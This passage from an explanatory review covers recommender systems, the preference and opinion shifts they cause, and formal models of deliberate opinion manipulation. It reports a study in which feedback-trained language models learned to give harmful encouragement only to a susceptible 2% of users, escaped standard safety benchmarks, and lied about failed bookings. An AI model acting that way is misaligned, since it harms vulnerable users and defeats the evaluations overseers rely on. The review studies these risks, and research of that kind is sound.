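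A neural network then takes a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over their next preferences. The choice rule converts this distribution into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices that users actually made. The network thus learns how preferences develop, even though the data do not record them.

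The same network can simulate a recommender that has never run. It estimates a user's next preferences from their history, the new recommender produces a slate, and the choice rule draws a simulated choice. The program adds the slate and the choice to the history and repeats the cycle. Many such runs forecast how the user's preferences would change. Earlier recommenders have already influenced existing users, so another network uses their later choices to estimate the preferences they started with. The researchers can then estimate how a user's preferences would have developed under the new system from the beginning.

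A forecast doesn't reveal whether a shift is bad. Carroll and his co-authors avoid defining bad shifts and instead list a few "safe shifts", changes they trust not to be especially harmful. They then penalize departures from these:

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb E\big[\,x_t\cdot u_t \;-\; x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\,\big]$$

In this formula, $x_t$ is the item the user chooses under the new recommender, $u_t$ is their preference vector under that recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what that vector would have been under a safe shift. Suppose the recommender has moved a user's preferences to (0, 1), the safe vector is (1, 0), and the user picks an item at (0, 1). The item is worth 1 under the user's actual preferences and 0 under the safe ones, so this step adds 1 to $D$.

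$D$ lacks some properties of a distance, although the paper calls it one. It reflects a change in preferences only through the items the user chooses. If the two preference vectors are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.6, 0.8) and the user picks an item at (1, 0), that step adds nothing to $D$, although people with these two preference vectors would disagree about most other items. $D$ can also be negative, when the chosen items suit the safe preferences better than the actual ones.

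The paper uses two safe shifts. One is no change, where $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the user's initial preference vector. The other, which the paper calls the natural preference shift, is the change that would occur if a random recommender chose the slates. The penalized recommender scores the items the user chooses by their value under the user's actual, initial and natural preferences, and maximizes the sum of the three scores. Because the scores have equal weight, this is equivalent to maximizing engagement minus one third of each of the two distances.

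### What the penalty achieved in simulation

All the users were simulated. Their preferences were directions on a circle, and nearly everyone started around 130°. At each step, users drifted toward preferences they expected upcoming content to satisfy, but they also gave some weight to their current ones. The researchers made users' choices more consistent around two directions, 80° and 270°, so that a recommender would earn more engagement from users there. They designed the setup so that this incentive would lead a long-horizon system to move users toward those directions.

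Reinforcement learning over the whole sequence concentrated users' preferences in one small region. The myopic recommender shifted them in the same direction, but less strongly. With random slates, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, measured by each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
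|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Unpenalized reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but by their initial preferences users would have valued its items at slightly below zero. Its sum is 35% below that of the unpenalized myopic recommender, whose sum is 40% below that of penalized reinforcement learning. The 35% gap is more informative because neither unpenalized system was trained on the sum, while the penalized system scored high partly because it was trained to maximize it. The penalty also reduced engagement by 30% compared with unpenalized reinforcement learning, which a company would probably not consider small.

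These results assume perfect knowledge of how the simulated users change. When the researchers trained recommenders in their learned simulation instead, the penalty still worked, with a true sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 without it. But the learned model estimated the unpenalized recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice its true value. The model still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but anyone using it to decide whether the unpenalized one was safe enough to deploy would have greatly underestimated the problem.

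The task would be harder with real users, whose preferences can change when their beliefs about the world change. The simulated users' preferences cannot change this way. Assuming the wrong rule for how users choose would also distort the inferred preferences. In simulation, the method tolerated a moderately wrong rule, and errors in predicting choices gave some warning of the mistake. On a real platform, researchers could check the model only against users' choices, not against the preferences behind them.

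### Compared with what change?

Carroll and colleagues would like to know how people would change if they could see and process all content without a recommender selecting it. Nobody can observe this, so the method uses a random recommender as a stand-in. Random slates remove the selection, but people still react to them, and their content depends on what creators happen to have posted.

The size of a penalty depends on the baseline used to measure a feed's effect. In Rossi's model, a supportive and an opposing feed move a mild supporter equally far from the opinion that random articles would produce. But the opposing feed moves this person 0.60 from their initial opinion, and the supportive feed only 0.30. A penalty based on the random feed would therefore be the same for both, while one based on the initial opinion would be twice as large for the opposing feed.

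Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, think that a better baseline wouldn't solve the problem. They approve of penalizing the wrong kind of shift but call the execution "lacking", because it ignores what the user thinks of the change. Some people want a recommender to change them. One of the two authors, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them. If a service gradually taught him to enjoy them, the 2022 method would count the change as unnatural, even though he would welcome it.

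A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing one didn't enjoy a guilty pleasure. People also have preferences about what they will want in the future and what should be allowed to change their preferences. For example, someone might accept a friend's influence on their taste in films but resent an advertiser's. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask for consent before showing it, somewhat as film classifications warn viewers before they watch. It could also show users its model of their preferences and let them correct it.

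The proposal needs the same forecasts of preference change that make the 2022 method difficult, and it needs them for individual recommendations. It also assumes that meta-preferences are harder to change than preferences. Ashton and Franklin argue that they are usually more stable, since passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. But they admit that a system could change the meta-preferences first and then the preferences, with the user's full approval. Nobody knows how easy that would be. Recording people's meta-preferences early would give some protection, but it would hold them to wishes they may later have good reasons to give up.

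This problem of timing is central to the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, which compares eight objectives for systems whose users' preferences can change. The objectives differ in which of a person's possible preferences are used to evaluate the system's actions.

| Objective | Preferences that judge the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the user has at each moment | Can reward converting people like Bob |
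| Final | Those the user has at the end | Gives earlier objections no weight |
| Initial | Those the user had at the start | Can lock people into old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, which must develop as they would without the system | Often permits only inaction |
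| Myopic | Current ones, for the next step only | Permits clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | All those the user could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

A system judged by users' initial preferences can still have reason to change people, even though the standard it is judged by stays fixed. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preferences encourages him to write, which changes his preferences, and then keeps encouraging him while he is miserable. The initial objective also fails Bob, because if he is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the best policy is to keep him one and to convert him back if he loses interest.

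The group now counts the natural-shifts objective, which resembles its own 2022 proposal, among the flawed objectives. It can still encourage unwanted influence, because actions that a person's natural preferences favor may change that person, as in Derek's case.

The most cautious objective allows a policy $\pi$ only if it satisfies

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\;\ge\; EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\qquad\text{for every }\theta$$

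where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged by preferences $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Every version of the person must find the system at least as good as its absence. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, the original Bob objects to every conspiracy video, so only inaction passes. The same test could permit software that orders mathematics exercises, if students would be glad of it both before and after they have learned the material.

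Carroll's group concludes that known objectives either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful. Their evidence consists of small constructed examples, which can show that an objective isn't safe everywhere but not that every objective fails in every application. The group thinks acceptable compromises may be possible, since people help one another without a theory of changing selves. They also suggest extending the formal preferences to cover changes in preferences, which would bring meta-preferences into the mathematics. Until someone does this, designers have to decide for themselves which changes are acceptable and what counts as the system doing nothing.

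### When only a few people are susceptible

A system can also adapt its influence to different people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been safety-trained. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

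In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. When all users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In a later version, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to recognize the 2% from their descriptions and earlier messages, gave them harmful encouragement and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. At first, these users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint. Personalization produced the harm here, because encouraging everyone would have lost far more approval from the 98% than it gained from the 2%.

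This is almost invisible in averages. If the chatbot goes from never harming the susceptible users to always harming them, the harm rate in the whole population rises by only two percentage points. Similarly, if a feed moved 2% of its users by a full point on the scale from −1 to 1 and left everyone else unchanged, the mean opinion would change by only 0.02, even though 2% of users on a platform the size of X is 11 million people. In Lanzetti's model, the average individual shift reveals more than the mean opinion does, but here it would also be just 0.02. To find the effect, an investigator has to look at the distribution of individual shifts, especially the largest ones, or know in advance which group to examine.

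Standard safety benchmarks for flattery and toxic language also failed to detect the behavior. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original on these public tests because the questions don't contain the personal cues that trigger it. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting replies to the kinds of users who appear in training, but only the developer has the training conversations.

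The remedies tested helped only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the benchmark scores but had little effect on the therapy chatbot's behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Another remedy used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. In a setting where the assistant's attempts to book tickets failed, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying that the booking had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

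The users in these experiments were also simulated, and the ratings rewarded bad advice by design. Most training covered only one or two exchanges. Training on up to ten became unstable and didn't significantly increase harmful behavior. The therapy result therefore concerns a system that finds people with exploitable preferences, which is easier than creating such preferences. On a platform with real feedback, a small susceptible minority is enough for the same process to begin.

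### How common is long-horizon training?

If recommenders on real platforms are all myopic, the incentive to change preferences is mostly a future problem, but the sources disagree about whether they are. De Pasquale and colleagues wrote in 2026 that reinforcement learning for recommendation was still largely experimental and not yet widely used in production. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that Facebook and other large platforms had begun to integrate it, and Carroll's 2022 paper credits work led by YouTube and Meta with significant gains in practice.

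Part of the disagreement comes from equating reinforcement learning with long horizons. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) examines two deployed recommenders that use reinforcement learning, OneRec and OxygenREC. It concludes that the training makes them match an existing ranking model and doesn't optimize long-term reward.

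Their own system, a music recommender developed at the Russian technology company VK, does look ahead, but only within a listening session. Each step ahead reduces the weight of a reward by 10%, so a like ten tracks later counts about a third as much as one now. They tested it on recorded data, not on live users. *RecoMind* (2025), a framework for bringing reinforcement learning to web-scale recommenders, also aims at satisfaction within a session and describes this as a step toward long-term optimization. A session may be long enough to change someone's mood, but it is a short time in which to change their political opinions.

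Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, has gone further. In *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe a system there that maximizes the value of the whole relationship between a user and an author, from the first click to following the author and sending gifts. It adjusts the scores of an existing ranking model, and in tests with live users it increased user satisfaction and the platform's profits. The system is meant to strengthen the attachment between users and authors, so changing what users want is part of the goal. Li and colleagues also say that reinforcement learning is already widely applied in recommendation, which is hard to reconcile with De Pasquale's account unless the two are describing different platforms or count different things as deployment.

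At least some large platforms therefore use long-horizon training, but these sources don't establish how many users it reaches or how often it optimizes for outcomes beyond a single session. Version tests can also select for preference shifts, even on platforms where every algorithm is myopic.

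## What opinion distribution would a deliberate manipulator choose?

An engagement-maximizing recommender changes opinions as a side effect. A government, party or advertiser that controls one might care about the opinions themselves, and its ideal distribution of opinions would depend on how it benefits from them. A seller who profits from every convert wants as many as it can afford. A government that needs a majority for its policies gains little from support beyond one half and may have a reason to keep the public divided.

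Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, turns that reason into a model. In each period an elite wants one of two policies, 0 or 1. Which one it wants depends on circumstances: with probability $\pi$ it is policy 1, independently of earlier periods. The elite can implement only a policy that has majority support, though it may pick either one if the public is split exactly in half. Before the decision, it can change the share of the public that supports policy 1 from $p$ to $p'$, at a cost $c(p'-p)$ that rises more and more steeply with the size of the change. Getting its preferred policy is worth $H$. If the elite currently wants policy $s$, the value of inheriting support $p$ is

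$$V_s(p)=\max_{p'}\Big\{H\cdot\mathbb 1[\text{policy } s \text{ wins}]-c(p'-p)+\beta\big[\pi V_1(p')+(1-\pi)V_0(p')\big]\Big\}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the next period. The elite's motives don't matter here. It could be enriching itself, or it could be a well-meaning government whose voters are slow to accept new evidence.

### Why a single elite would prefer a divided public

If $H$ is 1 and the cost is 25 times the square of the change in support, a shift of 0.2 costs exactly 1, so in the last period the elite will shift support by up to 20 percentage points. Suppose it wants policy 1. If support is at 35%, the elite raises it to 50% at a cost of 0.56. If support is at 25%, reaching 50% would cost 1.56, which is more than $H$, so the elite leaves support unchanged.

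The next version of the example adds an earlier period that counts as much as the last, and the elite is equally likely to want either policy in the last period. Support for policy 1 is again 35%, but the elite currently wants policy 0, which already has 65% support, so it has no immediate reason to persuade anyone. If it wants policy 1 next, persuasion will cost 0.56, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.28. Raising support for policy 1 to 40% in the earlier period costs 0.06 and cuts the expected later cost to 0.13, for a total of 0.19. The elite therefore does best by campaigning against its own current policy until its majority falls to 60%.

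This is an example of what Kunievsky calls the polarization pull. Every optimal move shifts opinion toward an even split or leaves it where it is. Crossing the 50% line never helps, because the elite can already choose either policy at exactly 50%, and going further takes more persuasion now and may take more again later. Moving opinion further from 50% on the same side is wasteful for similar reasons. Kunievsky proves that the result also holds when the elite plans over an unlimited future. An even split is then the most valuable opinion distribution to start from, and an elite that reaches it keeps opinion there.

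The pull does not always move opinion. In the two-period example, the elite leaves opinion alone if support for policy 1 is below about 25% or above about 75%, so a society close to consensus can stay that way. The size of the shift also depends on how likely the elite is to want policy 1 next time. Starting from 35% support, the elite in the example moves opinion a third of the way to an even split, but it would move it only 9% of the way if that chance were 10%, and 47% of the way if it were 90%.

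Suppose AI makes persuasion four times cheaper, so that the cost is 6.25 times the square of the change. The elite would then shift support by up to 40 points in the last period, and in the first it would act at any level of support between about 1% and 99%. Kunievsky concludes that cheaper persuasion speeds up the move toward an even split, but the proof holds the value of future opinion distributions fixed while the cost changes. Cheaper persuasion also makes it less urgent to prepare for a change of policy. In the example the two effects cancel, and the elite moves support from 35% to 40%, as it did before. With other cost curves, cheaper persuasion can make the move smaller. If we add 5,000 times the fourth power of the change to the original cost, which makes persuasion more expensive, the elite's precautionary move from 40% support grows from 3.3 to 4.1 points. The claim that cheaper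 persuasion leads the elite to intervene in a wider range of societies is therefore better supported than the claim about speed.

### Rival elites

An even split is less attractive when there is a rival, because the rival can tip it just as easily. Kunievsky adds a second elite that always wants the opposite policy and takes turns in power with the first. An elite about to lose power may want to leave opinion just far enough from 50% that the rival wouldn't gain by overturning the majority. In the original example, these "semi-lock" positions are 30% and 70%, because the cost of moving opinion from either one to 50% equals what the rival would gain.

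The table shows the level of support for policy 1 that an elite would choose in the first of two periods if it currently wants that policy. The other assumptions are unchanged.

| Initial support | One elite, cost factor 25 | One elite, cost factor 6.25 | Facing a rival, cost factor 25 | Facing a rival, cost factor 6.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
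| 60% | 57% | 57% | 70% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% | 67% | 75% | 90% |

At 60% support and the higher cost, an elite without a rival reduces its majority to keep its options open, while an elite with a rival enlarges it for protection. When there is a rival, a lower persuasion cost lets the elite turn 25% support into an even split, but it also pushes the semi-lock positions out to 10% and 90%, so an elite that starts with 75% support moves the public closer to consensus. If the cost factor falls below 4, the rival can profitably overturn even unanimous support. Kunievsky finds a similar pattern in simulations over a long horizon. Cohesive majorities can last when persuasion costs are high, because neither elite disturbs them, but when costs are low, neither elite can deter the other and opinion converges to an even split.

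### How much depends on the premises?

In the model, polarization is highest when opinion is evenly split. If people either support or oppose a policy, and a share $p$ support it, the variance of opinion is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50%. But an even split between mild supporters and mild opponents involves little disagreement. The elite in the model wants a public whose majority is easy to change. If people are harder to persuade the further their opinions have to move, a public with mild opinions would suit the elite better than two hostile camps. Kunievsky acknowledges that other measures of polarization exist and that dislike of opponents can grow while views on policy stay the same. The model is therefore better read as a prediction of narrow majorities than of hostility.

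The even split also comes from the voting rule. If policy 1 needed two-thirds support and policy 0 won otherwise, the elite would, by the same argument, move opinion toward two-thirds support for policy 1. Because there are only two policies, the elite also can't offer a compromise, as governments often do to win a majority without persuading anyone.

In the model, an elite that pays enough always gets exactly the level of support it aims for. Suppose instead that chance events typically shift support by 3 percentage points between the campaign and the decision. An elite that aims for exactly 50% then loses half the time, while one that aims for 55% wins about 95% of the time. The elite would still have a reason to avoid large majorities, but it would aim somewhat above 50%. The model also assumes that opinion stays where the elite leaves it, at no further cost. This is hard to reconcile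 with most models of opinion dynamics, in which people keep influencing each other after the campaign is over.

### When pushing harder backfires

In Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, a recommender tries to bring everyone to opinion 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Each person's next opinion is a weighted average of their neighbors' opinions and their own response to the recommendation $u$. For a person at $x$, that response is

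$$\psi(x,u)=u\,e^{-\alpha(u-x)^2}$$

It equals $u$ if the recommendation matches the person's opinion and falls to 0 as the gap widens. A larger $\alpha$ means people accept only recommendations close to their own view.

Suppose the recommender broadcasts the same $u$ to everyone forever. A population that shares a single opinion $x$ keeps it if $x=\psi(x,u)$, and $x=u$ is always a solution. With $\alpha=4$, it is the only solution when $u$ is below 0.7835. Above that threshold, two more solutions appear in a fold bifurcation. The lower of these two is stable, so opinion can get stuck there. The other is the boundary between populations that get stuck and those that don't.

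At $u=0.7$, any population whose members all start with the same opinion ends up at 0.7. At $u=0.9$, such a population rises to 0.9 if it starts above about 0.55, but falls to about 0.05 if it starts below that. A population at 0.3 would end up less supportive than it began, and far less supportive than the milder message would have made it. This contradicts the premise that a larger effort always produces a larger shift.

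However, the backfire depends on what the model assumes about rejected messages. As the gap between message and opinion widens, the response goes to 0, which is the neutral opinion, so someone who dismisses a strong message is drawn toward neutrality instead of staying put. If we replace the response with $x+(u-x)\,e^{-\alpha(u-x)^2}$, so that a dismissed message leaves people where they were, $x=u$ is the only solution and the threshold disappears. Strong messages then work slowly on distant audiences but don't backfire. The original rule may suit topics on which people drift back to indifference when nothing they hear appeals to them, but it isn't evidence that forceful campaigns backfire in general.

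Personalized recommendations avoid the trap in this model. Grünter and colleagues prove that a recommender with access to each person's opinion can bring everyone to 1 from any starting point, by always recommending content a limited distance above their current opinion. With $\alpha=4$, someone at 0 would see content at 0.35. If $\alpha$ isn't known exactly, the recommender can still succeed, more slowly, if it is designed for the least receptive plausible audience. It can fail if it is designed for people more open than the real audience. Personalization therefore adds more control here than in the linear model, where a broadcast could already take the mean opinion anywhere.

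### Holding a distribution in place

An opinion distribution is of little use to a manipulator if it doesn't last. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, separate clusters last forever if there are no random shocks to people's opinions. *Computation and Control of Unstable Steady States for Mean Field Multiagent Systems* (Bicego, Kalise and Pavliotis, 2024) adds these shocks. If they are weak, clusters still form and can last a long time, but they eventually merge into one.

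A controller who wants several camps therefore has to keep them from merging. A plan fixed in advance is unreliable because small deviations from the divided state grow. Bicego and colleagues instead let the controller repeatedly observe the current distribution, plan 100 time units ahead and apply only the beginning of the plan. In a simulation lasting 1,000 time units, this kept the clusters apart, while the same population without control moved to consensus. Keeping the public divided thus requires continual measurement and effort in this model, whereas in Kunievsky's an even split maintains itself. In another test, the same method prevented clusters from forming and kept the population evenly spread out.

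The simulation makes the controller's job easier by letting it push opinions directly. It also joins the two ends of the opinion scale into a circle. This simplifies the mathematics, but it is an odd way to represent politics because it puts the most extreme supporters next to the most extreme opponents.

Influence can also fade because people stop listening. *Control of kinetic opinion dynamics in popularity-adaptive social networks* (Albi, Calzola and Piu, 2025) models a population in which people with opinions close to the average tend to gain contacts and outliers tend to lose them. In one simulation, a quarter of the population starts as well-connected leaders with opinions around 0.5. The rest are followers with fewer contacts and opinions between −0.9 and −0.1. When the controller only pushed the leaders' opinions toward 0.5, the leaders lost their contacts and drifted into a compromise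 with the followers. When it only supported the leaders' contacts, the compromise moved closer to the leaders' view. The population reached 0.5 only when the controller did both. Leaders had a weaker pull when they made up as little as 1% of the population.

Another simulation had two rival groups of leaders, at −0.5 and 0.5, each a quarter of the population. Without control, everyone drifted to the center. With equal control on both sides, two lasting poles formed with a group of undecided followers between them. When control was penalized 100 times as heavily for one side, the other side won over all the followers. The division in the equal case is a stalemate that neither side wanted, whereas Kunievsky's single elite chooses an even split. An observer couldn't tell from the opinion distribution alone whether a stalemate or a single elite had divided a society.

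### Adding messages, placing advocates and withholding contact

Estrada and colleagues compare models by what the manipulator can change. The most powerful manipulator directly influences each person's opinion. If the rule for social influence is continuous, it can move everyone from any starting opinions to any target. A manipulator that works through leaders has less freedom, because it influences followers only indirectly and, in the standard version, must apply the same push to every leader.

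In the voter model, each person repeatedly copies the opinion of a randomly chosen contact. Committed advocates never change their own opinion but keep influencing others. If rival advocates reach everyone equally, the equation in the review implies that the long-run expected share of each opinion equals its advocates' share of the total advocacy. Equal advocacy gives an even split, and a side with twice its rival's advocacy gets two-thirds. If only one side has advocates, everyone eventually adopts its opinion, so an even split lasts only if both sides have them.

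An advocate can also misrepresent its views. In one model covered by the review, a single liar who presents a different opinion to each person can unite a population that would otherwise split into clusters. A weak liar can benefit from a strong one with a different goal, because the strong liar may shift people's opinions to where the weak one can influence them.

A platform that changes only who hears whom is more limited. As in Sprenger's model, opinions can't leave their current range if people only move toward what they hear. If an opinion gap is too wide for the people on either side to listen to each other, no change to the network can close it. Mistakes can also be permanent, because once everyone has moved below the target, nobody remains to pull the population back up. Estrada and her co-authors nevertheless suggest that changing the balance of people's social media content may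 be more realistic than controlling their opinions directly.

Gezha and Kozitsin (2026), in *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, study a platform that can only allow or block contacts that would otherwise have taken place. They prove that an optimal policy exists when the platform assigns a fixed penalty to each opinion and tries to minimize the total. This control can also counter polarization. In a simulation where bots promoted one extreme, the share of neutral people reached 38% without platform intervention and was higher under both ranking rules tested.

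Their paper includes response rates estimated from an online social network, which give a sense of how large the effect might be. People with the first of two opinions switch with probability 2.5% after contact with someone who agrees with them and 4.8% after contact with someone who disagrees. For people with the second opinion, the figures are 4.9% and 6.6%. If everyone can meet everyone, about 64% of the population eventually holds the first opinion. That share falls to 42% if the platform blocks half of the contacts that might change the minds of people with the second opinion, and rises to 81% if it does the same for people with the first.

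These large effects assume that people change their minds only after contact with someone. But many who switched after hearing from someone who agreed with them would probably have switched anyway. If all of them would have, and blocking contact prevents only the additional switches that follow disagreement, the same platform can move the first opinion's share only between about 62% and 68%. The response rates are consistent with both interpretations, so we can't use them to determine how much a platform could shift opinion by withholding contact.

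Withheld contact is hard for users to notice because they don't see what is missing. Shadow banning, which hides a user's posts from others without telling that user, is the best-known form. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020), a statistical study of Twitter, noted that platforms acknowledged automatic moderation but denied shadow banning.

Even the direction of the effect depends on how people influence each other. *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (2019) uses the Friedkin–Johnsen model with two groups that hold opposite innate opinions. Contacts within a group hardly affect the final spread of opinions, but contacts across groups reduce it sharply. If innate opinions are −1 and 1 and each person gives every contact the same weight as their own innate opinion, the variance of final opinions is about 0.008 with five cross-group contacts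 per person and 0.11 with one. The paper calls the low-variance case a "fragile consensus" because a network administrator could undo it by removing a few connections.

In *Manipulating Collective Opinion through Social Network Intervention* (Hata, Lambiotte and colleagues, 2025), reducing contact has the opposite effect. In the paper's model, like-minded people reinforce each other's views, and opinions fade to neutral without reinforcement. With the simulation's settings, two opposing camps can last only if interaction strength is above about 43, while a one-sided population can last at any strength above 20. If a platform hides enough posts to lower the strength from 50 to 30, the two camps become unstable and the population moves to one side. It stays there after the posts return, because the one-sided state is also stable at 50.

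The platform needs no information about its users to do this, but it can't choose which side wins. It also can't restore the two camps by changing contacts alone, because that takes an outside influence such as propaganda. Adding contacts can have a similar result. *Depolarization of opinions on social networks through random nudges* (Pal, Kumar and Santhanam, 2022) found that a few random connections reduced polarization, while too many led to radicalization. A platform that wanted a particular opinion distribution would therefore need to know how its users influence each other to predict whether hiding posts would unite them, divide them or move them all to one side.

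## How does a language model that many people write and read through shift their opinions?

A language model that edits a post before its author publishes it, or explains the post to a reader, changes the message itself, whereas a recommender only selects which posts people see. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a tool for improving posts, which it discontinued in 2026. X has an "Explain this post" button that adds context written by the language model Grok. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, study what happens to opinions when the members of a social network communicate through one such model.

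In a hypothetical example, a user drafts a post saying that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalizing education. A language model returns a livelier version that urges readers to "embrace the potential of AI", and the user publishes it. If the same model edits millions of posts this way, the posts will make the public seem keener on AI than it is.

### What the edits do to a post

To find out whether real models do this, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested nine language models from five families on human-written texts about 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. They asked the models to turn single-sentence arguments into posts and to improve existing Twitter posts, while keeping the user's voice and meaning.

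The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). Five programs each converted the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the average embedding of texts that people had labeled "in favor" and the average for "against". The closer it was to the "in favor" average, the higher the score. The final score combined the five results, giving more weight to the more accurate programs. Together, the programs matched the human labels for about 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments. The score measures the programs' confidence that a text is in favor, which can differ from how strongly its writer supports the position.

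The researchers then subtracted the score of each original from the score of its edited version. They dropped edits that switched sides, since a user would probably reject those, although including them gave similar results. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, shifted the Twitter posts significantly on every topic, and toward "in favor" on all but atheism. The topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so partisanship can't fully explain the shifts, and the model may partly just be making posts more positive. Most of the other models showed similar patterns.

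The models' stated views correlated only moderately with their edits, at 0.41. When asked about atheism, the models gave favorable answers, but their edits tended to shift users' posts against it, so an audit based only on their answers would have gotten the direction wrong.

### One extra neighbor for everyone

The mathematical model adds an editing step to Friedkin–Johnsen averaging. With opinions between 0 and 1, innate opinion $u_i$ and stubbornness now written $\lambda_i$, person $i$'s next opinion is

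$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda_i\,u_i+(1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,f\big(x_j(t)\big),\qquad f(x)=m\,x+(1-m)\,\nu$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight that $i$ gives to $j$, and $f$ describes how the AI changes an opinion as it passes from one person to another. The AI moves every opinion part of the way toward $\nu$, the one position that editing leaves unchanged. A smaller $m$ means heavier editing. With $m=0.9$ and $\nu=0.7$, readers perceive an opinion of 0.3 as 0.34 and an opinion of 0.9 as 0.88.

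Multiplying out the formula shows that $\nu$ has weight $(1-\lambda_i)(1-m)$ in each person's average. The AI therefore acts like one extra contact whom everyone shares and who never changes their mind. If stubbornness $\lambda_i$ is 0.2 and $m$ is 0.9, the AI gets 8% of the weight, the person's real contacts get 72%, and their innate opinion gets 20%.

The effect on the average opinion is easy to calculate if everyone is equally stubborn and the total weight that each person receives from others is the same, as it is when friends influence each other equally. The long-run average $\bar x$ then satisfies

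$$\bar x=\lambda\,\bar u+(1-\lambda)\big[m\,\bar x+(1-m)\,\nu\big]$$

where $\bar u$ is the average innate opinion. Without the AI, the average would stay at $\bar u$. Solving for the difference gives

$$\bar x-\bar u=\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)}\;\cdot\;(1-m)(\nu-\bar u)$$

The last part, $(1-m)(\nu-\bar u)$, is the one-off bias, the average change from editing everyone's innate opinion once. The fraction is the amplification factor. Suppose the average innate opinion is 0.5 and the other numbers are as before. The one-off bias is 0.02 and the amplification factor is about 2.86, so the population's average opinion settles about 0.057 higher. The bias compounds because people who have moved slightly toward $\nu$ write posts that are closer to it, and the AI then edits those posts too.

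Stubbornness matters a great deal, as the same example shows:

| Stubbornness | Amplification factor | Lasting shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.6 | 0.131 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.095 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.057 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

The factor is always below $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$, so there is no amplification if people give their innate opinion at least half the weight. If they give it no weight, the population ends up at $\nu$ however light the editing is, and $m$ only determines how long that takes. Unlike the reshuffling in Lanzetti's model, this shift would show up in a poll, but the poll would not show what caused it.

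### Pulling opinions together or pushing them apart

Evidence from readers suggests that AI editing can push opinions further apart, whereas the formula assumes that it brings them closer together ($m$ below 1). In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another paragraph from the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or full text, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. With AI help, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident.

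Suppose instead that editing in the example exaggerates each opinion's distance from the midpoint by a tenth, with stubbornness still at 0.2. A group whose members read only each other and whose average innate opinion is 0.7 settles at 0.83, while an opposing group that starts from an average of 0.3 settles at 0.17. If the two groups are equally large and everyone reads everyone, the exaggerations cancel and have no lasting effect. So an assistant with no political lean could still polarize a segregated population, which cannot happen in a model with a single $\nu$ and $m$ below 1.

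For either effect to spread, readers also have to respond to the edited text. In a follow-up by Röttger and colleagues, about 8,000 readers rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.4 points further toward the paragraph's position than human-written ones did. This advantage was 2.9 points when the AI had strongly changed how the writer came across, and it disappeared when the AI had changed that impression little. The researchers attribute the advantage to this distortion. But in their main study, AI changed impressions most when the original paragraph was weak, so part of the advantage may come from good paragraphs persuading better than poor ones.

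### How far the bias spreads through a network

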